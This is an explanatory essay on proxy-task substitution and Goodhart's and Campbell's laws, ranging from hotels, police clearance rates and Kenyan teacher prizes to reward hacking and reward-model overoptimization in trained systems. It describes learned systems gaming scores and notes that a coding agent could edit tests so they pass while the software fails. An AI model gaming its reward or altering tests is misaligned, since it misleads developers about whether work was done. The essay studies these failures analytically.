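# Proxy-task substitution and metric gaming: how people and AI systems meet the measure and miss the task

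## Measures, tasks and what it means to substitute one for the other

Proxy-task substitution means doing what raises the measure of a task instead of doing the task itself. It occurs wherever one party judges another by something countable, including in offices, schools, police forces, armies and computer systems that learn from scores. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each given it their own names, which overlap enough to cause confusion.

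A hotel manager wants clean rooms but has no time to inspect them all, so she pays the cleaner a fixed sum for every room he logs as done. For some weeks, the rooms he logs are clean. Then he notices that cleaning a room properly takes twenty-five minutes, while making the bed, emptying the bin and spraying air freshener takes five, and that he earns the same either way. He starts logging more rooms, and the bathrooms get steadily dirtier.

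The manager is the *principal*, whoever sets a task and wants its outcome. The cleaner is the *agent*, whoever or whatever does the task. A trained computer system can also be an agent. Clean rooms are the *intended outcome*, the state of the world that the principal wants the task to bring about. The number of logged rooms is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. The cleaner's *score* is the figure the manager records for him on a given day. Using a proxy can be reasonable, because much of what people want from a school or a police force can't be measured directly. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as statistics that serve as a proxy for such phenomena.

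*Proxy-task substitution* is doing what raises the score instead of what brings about the intended outcome. The definition deliberately leaves out intent. A new cleaner who knows nothing about hotels, tries several routines and settles into whichever pays best is substituting, even though he may sincerely believe that bed, bin and spray are what "doing a room" means. *Metric gaming* is narrower, and means substitution by an agent that knows the score and the intended outcome have diverged. An experienced cleaner who follows the same routine knowing that it leaves the bathrooms dirty is therefore gaming the metric, while the newcomer isn't. The distinction matters in practice because an inspection can establish that the rooms are dirty, but establishing what the agent knew takes further evidence. With a trained system, it may not even be clear what that evidence would look like.

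### Telling substitution from other failures

A good number beside a bad result does not by itself show that someone substituted the measure for the task. A hotel cleaner might scrub every bathroom for the full twenty-five minutes and log it accurately, but leave the rooms dirty because the supplier secretly watered down the disinfectant. This would be an honest failure. Or the manager might want the carpets shampooed daily, and he might do it so thoroughly that they never dry. He would have done what she wanted, and her mistake would be wanting it. Or the log might be accurate and the rooms spotless, but the manager might misread the rising total as evidence that the whole hotel is clean, even though the log never covered the filthy lobby.

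The first question in sorting these cases is whether the state of the world that the principal set as the task came about. It did with the wet carpets and the spotless rooms, so the fault there lies in the goal or in the manager's inference. If it did not, the next question is whether the agent would have worked differently had the principal kept the same task but scored something else. The man with the weak disinfectant would scrub exactly as before if he were paid by the hour, so his failure is not substitution. The lemon sprayer would start on the bathrooms if his pay depended on bathroom inspections. Because his conduct changes with the score, he has substituted the measure for the task, and this is gaming only if he also knew what he was doing.

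Researchers can rarely run that comparison as an experiment, but they can observe it when principals change their measures. The American psychologist Donald Campbell gives a well-known example, drawn from studies of Soviet industry, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In his account, factories that planners judged by the weight of their output made their heaviest items, such as the largest nails, while those judged by the number of items made whatever was easiest to produce, such as the smallest nails. Both measures led to a surplus of things nobody needed and a shortage of things people did need.

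The question about the goal can be the harder one, because principals often leave the intended outcome unstated. In Texarkana, in the United States, an experiment in "performance contracting" paid outside firms to teach undereducated children, with the fee depending on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The firms were found to be teaching the answers to particular items on the final test. Campbell reports that they defended themselves by saying the agreed goal was simply a higher score on that test. If they were right, they had met a badly chosen goal, not substituted a measure for the task. Most people found the defence scandalous, and it does look weak, because the programme existed to make up for poor schooling and knowing the answers to one test does not do that. But this objection works only because the programme's purpose was evident from something other than the contract. Evidence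 about an intended outcome has to come from outside the measure, either from why the principal set the task or from what would have made the principal complain.

### Where the idea came from

V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper "Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements" called quantitative measures useful but objected to indiscriminate faith in them. According to a summary by Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, Ridgway examined cases with a single measure, several measures and composites of many, and found undesirable consequences in all of them, so adding measures was no obvious cure. In one case, a public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they did. Campbell, who cites Ridgway's "pessimistic essay", writes that staff in such offices who were rated by cases handled did quick interviews that helped little. Rating them by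 people placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglect those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming".

According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway's most quoted point is that staff are likely to treat even a measure kept purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. If he was right, staff may still substitute the measure for the task after the bonus is removed.

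Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. According to Goodhart (1997), *Whither Now?*, the Bank preferred a broad definition of money, which included interest-bearing deposits, as its main gauge. It also used his result as one argument for lifting the direct limits on bank lending in 1971, reasoning that if demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, it could be controlled through interest rates alone. Banks were then free to compete, and they offered so much interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The relationship Goodhart had estimated for broad money broke down within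 a couple of years, while the one for narrow money, which excluded those deposits, stayed stable. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of rules. He also noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned the observation into a joke, "Goodhart's law", which held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account that centralbankonline's *Goodhart’s law* (2018) reproduces, he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation and names the 1984 reprint as the best place to find it. In his 1997 memoir he words it more bluntly, specifying that governments do the controlling and omitting "tend to". The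 softer version fits the evidence better, since he had seen the breakdowns in most developed countries but not all, and only in the turbulent years from 1972 to 1974. As Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, the law concerns regularities that are real, rather than coincidental, but depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. In Britain the limits on lending were such an institution, and the Bank had removed them.

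In the same year, the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", which collected examples of organisations that reward one kind of behaviour and hope for another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward may be a sensible way to do so. This is a fair objection to quick diagnoses. A university may really want the research, even if its prospectus promises good teaching, and then a professor who neglects students for research is doing what the university wants. A mismatch between what an organisation rewards and what it says it wants is a reason to look for substitution, but doesn't establish it.

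Campbell presented a version of his paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974 and issued the text in December 1976. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, therefore say that his law arguably has precedence over Goodhart's. Campbell spoke of "laws", in the plural, and his formulation makes two claims. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to damage the very activity that it should be tracking.

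His police example shows both. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could inflate this rate by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case, and nobody could easily check because there was no independent record of complaints. The justice system itself also got worse. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, on whom Campbell relies here, found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and believed that many of these confessions were false.

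Campbell supports the words "the more" with a comparison from Chicago. The vote there had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. He thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, but until shortly before he wrote, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so people had little reason to falsify it. His evidence is, as he says, "predominantly anecdotal", but the comparison is clever because the better-guarded number was the less reliable one.

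Goodhart's and Campbell's claims are therefore different, even though people use the names interchangeably. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. When it breaks, the principal loses the ability to predict and steer, even if no one has cheated. A borrower who took a cheap loan and deposited it was not trying to deceive the Bank about the money supply. Campbell's is about people under pressure, and the damage reaches the work itself. If a police chief stopped looking at clearance rates, the misleading number would no longer matter, but burglars would already have been sentenced. Goodhart's later account comes closer to Campbell's. It adds that authorities who have set a target want to be seen to hit it, and may ignore manipulation of the result by those they regulate.

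Neither Goodhart nor Campbell wrote the sentence that most people know as Goodhart's law. Keith Hoskin opened *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) by giving the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which reveals less about any particular student the more everyone expects to get one. The short version is easy to repeat but omits Campbell's second claim. *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, a brief note on the confusion, quotes Cat Hicks's suspicion that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. Manheim and Garrabrant divide what is now called Goodhart's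 law into four variants. They also retell the popular story of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed snakes, but they call it a "supposed" event, and it is safer to treat it as a parable.

### The same terms for systems that learn

Computer scientists encountered the problem in *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, a program attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The developer is the principal and the program is the agent. The intended outcome affects training only through the score, so the program is in much the same position as the new cleaner who tries routines and keeps those that are rewarded. When a learned system earns a high score by means its designers did not intend, researchers call it *reward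 hacking* or *specification gaming*. Although "gaming" suggests intent, neither term implies that the system knows anything about its designers' wishes.

Developers can score a game of chess by its rules, but they have no such rules for judging whether an answer to a medical question is helpful, so they often use a *reward model*. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a separate model to predict those choices. Its predictions become the score when they train the main system. This score is two steps removed from helpfulness, since predicted approval can differ from actual approval, and people can approve of a wrong answer.

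A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. To turn one into an agent that does programming work, developers connect it to a computer. The model reads an instruction and writes code. A surrounding program runs the code and returns the output or error message, which the model reads before writing again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Developers usually check the result with automated tests, which are small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Passing these tests is a proxy for the intended outcome, working software. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the tests so that they pass even when the software doesn't work.

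A *held-out test* checks the same task, but the agent can neither see it nor prepare for it. The manager who opens a bathroom door at random is using one, and Texarkana could have done so by using an exam that the contractors had never seen. If code passes the visible tests and fails the held-out ones, the visible score overstated how well the software works. An honest programming mistake can also produce this gap, so an evaluator still has to ask what the agent would have done under a different measure.

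## Why selecting hard on an imperfect measure loses the goal

A firm gives a test to a thousand applicants for one job. None of them has cheated or practised. Each applicant's true value to the firm, V, is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test is imperfect, so the score is V + E, where the error E is drawn independently from the same distribution. The firm sees only the scores and hires the applicant with the highest one.

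If the firm could see V, it would hire someone worth about 3.24 on average, the expected maximum of a thousand standard normal draws. The top score averages about 4.58, because the standard deviation of the scores is √2 times that of V. But V and E vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the top score, and the person the firm hires is worth only about 2.29, nearly a third less than if it could see V. If the firm takes the score at face value, it also thinks its new employee is about twice as good as he is.

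Suppose the candidates are a thousand versions of a computer program, and a developer scores them all and keeps the best. If E reflects something the programs do, such as writing long answers that the scoring procedure overrates, the winner will tend to write long answers. The developer would have kept a program that behaves differently if she had scored something else, so this is substitution, even though no version of the program had any information about being scored. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times.

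### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect in the hiring example *regressional*. Anyone who selects on an inexact measure selects partly for its error, and they write that this "cannot be avoided". Their paper grew out of an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which uses basketball as its example. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, whose height the post gives as 6 feet 3 inches. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove an exact rule for normal errors in an appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When V and E both average zero, a candidate's expected V is the score multiplied by V's share of the total variance, which is one half in the hiring example.

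On its own this effect is fairly mild. With a million applicants instead of a thousand, the winner would be worth about 3.44, so the firm still gains by choosing from a larger pool, but the winner's worth rises more slowly than the winning score. Under the same rule V never falls as the score rises, so if it does fall, there must be another cause.

In the *extremal* variant, selection leads into a range where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading would then underestimate the damage at the highest readings.

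In the *causal* variant, the principal's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. A company may measure the wind in a valley accurately and interpret the measurements correctly, but if it then fills the valley with windmills, they may slow the wind enough to spoil its forecast.

Only the *adversarial* variant needs another party with aims of its own. It covers agents who know which measure the principal will use and act on that knowledge, like the police officers who recorded complaints only after solving them. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant the closest to Campbell's law. Such an agent can exploit any of the other three variants, for instance by steering the principal towards candidates whose errors suit the agent. The variants often occur together, so their names are more useful for working out what went wrong than for classifying cases.

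### When the errors have heavy tails

The even split between V and E comes from the shape of the bell curve. Normal values become rare faster and faster towards the extremes, so a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a V of 5 and an E of 5 than from an ordinary V and an E of 10. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose V is still normal, but the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³. Errors above 20 are then only eight times rarer than errors above 10, while only about one in 3.5 million applicants has a V above 5. Almost everyone who scores 20 will therefore have an ordinary V and an enormous error.

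Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. They assume that the error is independent of V, that it is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger technical sense, and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the principal raises the bar, the scores of the candidates who clear it keep rising, but their average V eventually falls back to the average for all candidates, so selecting by score is no better than picking at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and V has no upper limit, expected V instead grows without bound as the bar rises.

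Developers who train a language model on a reward model often try to limit the damage by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. They measure the drift by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when nothing has changed. For each possible output, it divides the new probability by the old one and takes the logarithm, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities.

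Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed rewards this penalty can fail completely, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". A model can behave almost exactly as before, but with a small probability c/t produce an output that scores above some huge number t. This adds at least about c to the average score. The divergence shrinks as t grows, because a heavy-tailed starting model already produced such outputs often enough that making them slightly more common increases the divergence very little. The average score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the model is hardly any more useful than before.

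Their proof shows that such models exist but not that training will find them, and they think score and divergence would more likely grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the results on random strings were less clear. When they searched for texts with extreme scores, they found only modest scores, on texts the chat model would almost never have written. They could not search every possible text, so they could not rule out heavy tails.

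Light tails are not enough, however, if the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample that is like a test that is exact for very good and very bad applicants but erratic for middling ones. V is standard normal again. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. The test is unbiased at every level of V. But only middling applicants can score above their true V, and in a large enough pool they get nearly all of the very highest scores, so selecting harder stops finding better people.

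Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as the principal pushes the score towards its maximum:

| Form | Link between score and goal among top scorers | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
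| Benign | Fades to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Goes to its minimum |

The hiring example is benign because the average V of the very best scorers keeps rising, even though their exact scores become less and less useful for telling who is better. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this remains true when normal errors are correlated with the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error. They also construct a strong case, in which the goal is never negative and large errors occur mainly where the goal is small, so selecting for the score means selecting the worst candidates. In this case, a thinner tail makes the goal collapse faster. Earlier work, which assumed that the error and the goal were independent, had linked thicker tails to worse outcomes, so "avoid heavy tails" is incomplete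 advice.

### Hackable proxies

All of this concerns averages over random candidates. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard and ask when a developer can be sure that raising the proxy will never lower the true reward. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

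J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any change that raises this proxy gains at least one clean room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

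That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but gives the owner an average of only 0.6 clean rooms, compared with 1.5 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

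The reasoning is simplest for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. If a non-trivial pair is unhackable, some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. Mixing those two in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best. Any other policy has the same proxy score as one mixture and the same true reward as a possibly different mixture. If the two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, so the pair would be hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so both measures rank policies identically.

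The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or those that are almost deterministic, because both sets contain a continuous range of policies, which is sufficient for the theorem to hold.

The theorem does not cover agents with a limited list of options. For any finite set with at least two policies that differ in what they do, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The robot with its yes-or-no rooms is an example. Infinite sets without a continuous region of policies may or may not have such a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, the one that is best on the proxy and a reference policy, and proves that its proxy is unhackable relative to those two. This guarantee is much weaker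 than one covering every policy an agent might learn, but it may address the comparison a developer cares about.

The theorem also does not show how much a developer would lose, or whether training would ever reach the bad policy. Under the definition, a pair is hackable even if the true reward falls only slightly. It is also hackable if some very good behaviour scores badly on the proxy, even when missing that behaviour hardly matters, as when a robot learning to wash dishes overlooks a way to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues accept that the definition is arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard clearly too restrictive and argues that a better definition would set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

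Experiments are needed to find out how often hackable proxies lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the effect across a wide range of environments.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring how far a language model drifts from the goal during training is expensive, because people have to rate its answers at every stage. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by replacing the human raters with a large reward model and defining its scores as the true measure of answer quality. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion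 parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They did the optimising in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, much as the firm picks an applicant. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had gone, the researchers used a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a distance of about 2.4. Counting from zero at the start, the gold score R followed these curves:

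- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the data, and their values differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, beyond which the chosen answers are worse than the initial model's. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, though its formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope. The researchers chose the parabola using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to the data they used to choose it.

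Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start, which lowers a. It can't explain why the gold score later falls, at least when the errors are normally distributed, and they attribute most of the fall, and most of b, to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training examples, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, and optimisation will push the answers past that point. Larger proxies had a smaller b, as one would expect if they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

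Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they conclude that the fall in Gao's curves probably comes from errors that depend on the true value, which fits the counterexamples about dependence. But they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Two further findings were less expected. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

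The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a reward model rather than a person. It is much like the proxies, so its errors may resemble theirs. The experiment also can't detect the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues add that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

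Later work has confirmed the general pattern more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that learn from people's preferences without training a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic alternative. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. It adds that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

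Other authors are more cautious. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and others in which the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that peak gold scores rise with the size of both the language model and the model that judges it. But this result rests on 16 configurations, and the authors say their close fit doesn't establish a universal law.

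### When a proxy stays safe to optimise

A proxy can be wrong about every answer and still do no harm if its errors leave the ranking unchanged. If a test gives every applicant ten points too many, the firm still hires the right person, however many apply. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a constant offset like this to show why such errors are harmless.

How selective a principal can safely be depends on the tails of the score's error as well as its correlation with the goal, so knowing the correlation alone isn't enough to set a limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives rough limits for errors that are independent of the goal. If the correlation is 0.99 and the errors are normal, the paper's formula implies that the score stays informative among the top scorers until the principal is choosing about one candidate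 in fifty billion. If the errors have a thick enough tail, choosing fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive at the same correlation. For such thick-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9 puts the limit at the top 49 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The amount of data also matters for reward models. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they did not find a clean formula for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, the gain in true reward can grow no faster than about √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. K should therefore grow in step with log M. If K grows more slowly, the developer wastes some of the data,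 and if it grows faster, she risks passing the peak. On this account, more data is a weak remedy, because going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. The difference from plain log M was much smaller, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. The evidence that returns to data diminish steeply is therefore strong, but support for the square root comes more from the proof than from these tests. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with models they train on the proxy.

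Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies. If the firm gave each applicant four tests with independent errors and averaged the results, the error variance would fall to a quarter, and the person it hired would be worth about 2.90 instead of 2.29. But averaging does not reduce an error that all four tests share, such as a tendency to overrate fluent talkers.

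## How rewards move effort towards what is measured

The applicants in the hiring example stay the same whatever the firm measures, but an employee whose pay depends on a score may change how she spends her time to raise that score.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between drilling her pupils for a test (d hours) and building their understanding (u hours). The value of her teaching is d × u, so neither kind of work is any use without the other. The test score is 3d + u, so an hour of drill adds three times as many points as an hour on understanding. If she cares only about value, she splits her time equally, which gives a value of 25 and a score of 20.

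The school now offers a bonus that makes each point on the test worth as much to her as three units of value. She still cares about value, so she maximises d × u + 3(3d + u). Since u is 10 − d, this equals 30 + 16d − d², which is highest when d = 8. She drills for eight hours and spends two on understanding. The score rises to 26 and the value falls to 16.

More generally, a bonus of b per point moves b hours from understanding to drill, until there are none left. The score is then 20 + 2b and the value is 25 − b². A small bonus does little damage, but the damage grows with the square of the bonus, while the score rises linearly. At b = 5 the pupils get only drill, the value is zero, and the score is 30, the highest she could achieve. A school that looked only at the scores would think each increase in the bonus had worked as well as the last.

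### Why the best bonus can be zero

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond to a bonus. In earlier theory, the worker had a single task. A bonus made him work harder, and employers had reason to limit it mainly because results depend partly on luck, so a worker who disliked risk would want extra pay for accepting an uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, or one task with several aspects, so that pay also affects how he divides his effort among them.

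In their model, the agent chooses a list of efforts t, one for each task, at a personal cost C(t). The principal gets a benefit B(t) but may be unable to observe it. What she observes is a set of signals, each of which depends on the efforts plus a normally distributed error. She pays a fixed sum and a bonus rate for each signal, and α is the list of those rates. The agent then chooses the efforts that bring him the most pay, net of their cost to him. Knowing this, the principal sets α to maximise what the two of them gain together:

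B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, Σ describes the errors in the signals, and αᵀΣα is the variance of his pay. The last term is the cost of making him bear risk. The fixed sum does not appear because it only affects how the two parties split the gain.

For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that how hard the agent finds his work depends only on his total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. Suppose there are two tasks, the principal can measure only the first, and the agent is willing to do a reasonable day's work for a fixed wage. On that wage he doesn't mind how he divides his day, so he is willing to divide it as she asks. But if she pays even a small bonus on the first task, an hour there earns more than an hour on the second and is no more tiring, so he drops the second task completely. If she needs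 both, the best bonus is zero. The teacher in the example moves her hours more gradually because she cares about the value of her work, but with her total hours fixed at ten, her pupils also do best when the bonus is zero.

A more accurate drill test would not solve this problem, which comes from the work the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed more generally that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the same time and attention become harder to measure.

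The conclusion depends on how much people would do without a bonus. In the 1991 dispute over teachers' pay that Holmstrom and Milgrom use as an illustration, supporters of bonuses expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Both could be right. If the teacher in the example works H hours instead of ten, the value of her teaching is H²/4 − b², so a bonus of 3 leaves her pupils better off only if it gets her to work at least 11 hours and 40 minutes. Much of the argument about performance pay is about whether it increases the total hours people work or only shifts hours from one task to another.

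Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest ways to direct effort without paying for it. An employer can restrict activities that compete with the job, and they argue that she should be strictest with staff whose work is hard to measure. A salesman on commission already has a reason not to run private errands in working hours, but an official on a fixed wage does not. The employer can also split the work into separate jobs, so that one teacher drills basic skills for a large bonus and another teaches higher-level thinking for a fixed wage. The bonus then doesn't take time away from higher-level thinking, although this works only if the two kinds of teaching can be separated.

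Some familiar facts fit the theory. A magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage, and franchise owners face strong incentives while managers of identical company-owned shops often get no bonus. But Holmstrom and Milgrom built the model partly to explain such facts, so the facts are weak evidence for it. A review by Prendergast (1999) draws a broader prediction from the theory, that employers will generally avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs.

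### A measure that is right on average

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that a bonus based on something other than the principal's real objective will generally give the agent the wrong incentives, even when the agent is indifferent to risk.

For instance, a gardener's effort is worth £1 a unit to his employer every day. Doing e units a day costs him the equivalent of e²/2 pounds, so each unit is harder than the last. If she could pay him £1 per unit, he would do one unit a day, and together they would gain 50p, which is £1 of work less 50p of effort. But she can only count visible changes in the garden. Each unit of effort earns two points on the half of the days when he plants, and none on the other half, when he weeds behind the shed.

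The average is still one point per unit of effort. But if she pays £1 a point, he does two units on planting days, which cost him as much as they are worth, and nothing on weeding days, so there is no gain. With this cost of effort, the best rate is the average of v × p divided by the average of p², where a unit of effort on a given day adds value v and p points. Here that is 50p a point. He then does one unit on planting days and still never weeds, and the average gain is 25p a day, half of what a good measure would give.

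The effect of a reward therefore depends on whether effort raises the measure on the same occasions and in the same tasks as it raises the value. If the teacher's test gave one point for each hour of either kind of work, no bonus would change how she split her time.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya prizes for good exam results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared these schools with 50 others over the programme's two years. The schools that got the offer were chosen at random from the 100, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. Teachers in the area were hard to dismiss and missed about a fifth of their working days.

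The charity judged each school by its average result in the district exams for grades 4 to 8, and gave prizes for high results and for improvement. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket, worth about $26, to a suit worth about $51, or 21 to 43 per cent of a teacher's typical monthly salary. Twenty-four of the 50 schools won a prize, so most teachers had a realistic chance of winning one.

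The charity had foreseen that schools might raise their averages by letting weak pupils drop out. To discourage teachers from allowing this, it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. It gave absentees 15 on each multiple-choice paper, less than they would probably have got by guessing, and 0 on the English essay.

By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this lead came from more pupils sitting the exam, which cost $2 and which not every enrolled pupil took. Participation was seven percentage points higher in the prize schools, but the dropout rate was no lower. Pupils who sat the exam scored 38 on average, while the formula gave absentees about 13. Getting more pupils to sit the exam was an easier way for teachers to avoid this penalty than keeping children in school. The higher participation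 added about 0.14 standard deviations to the formula score, and better marks added about 0.08.

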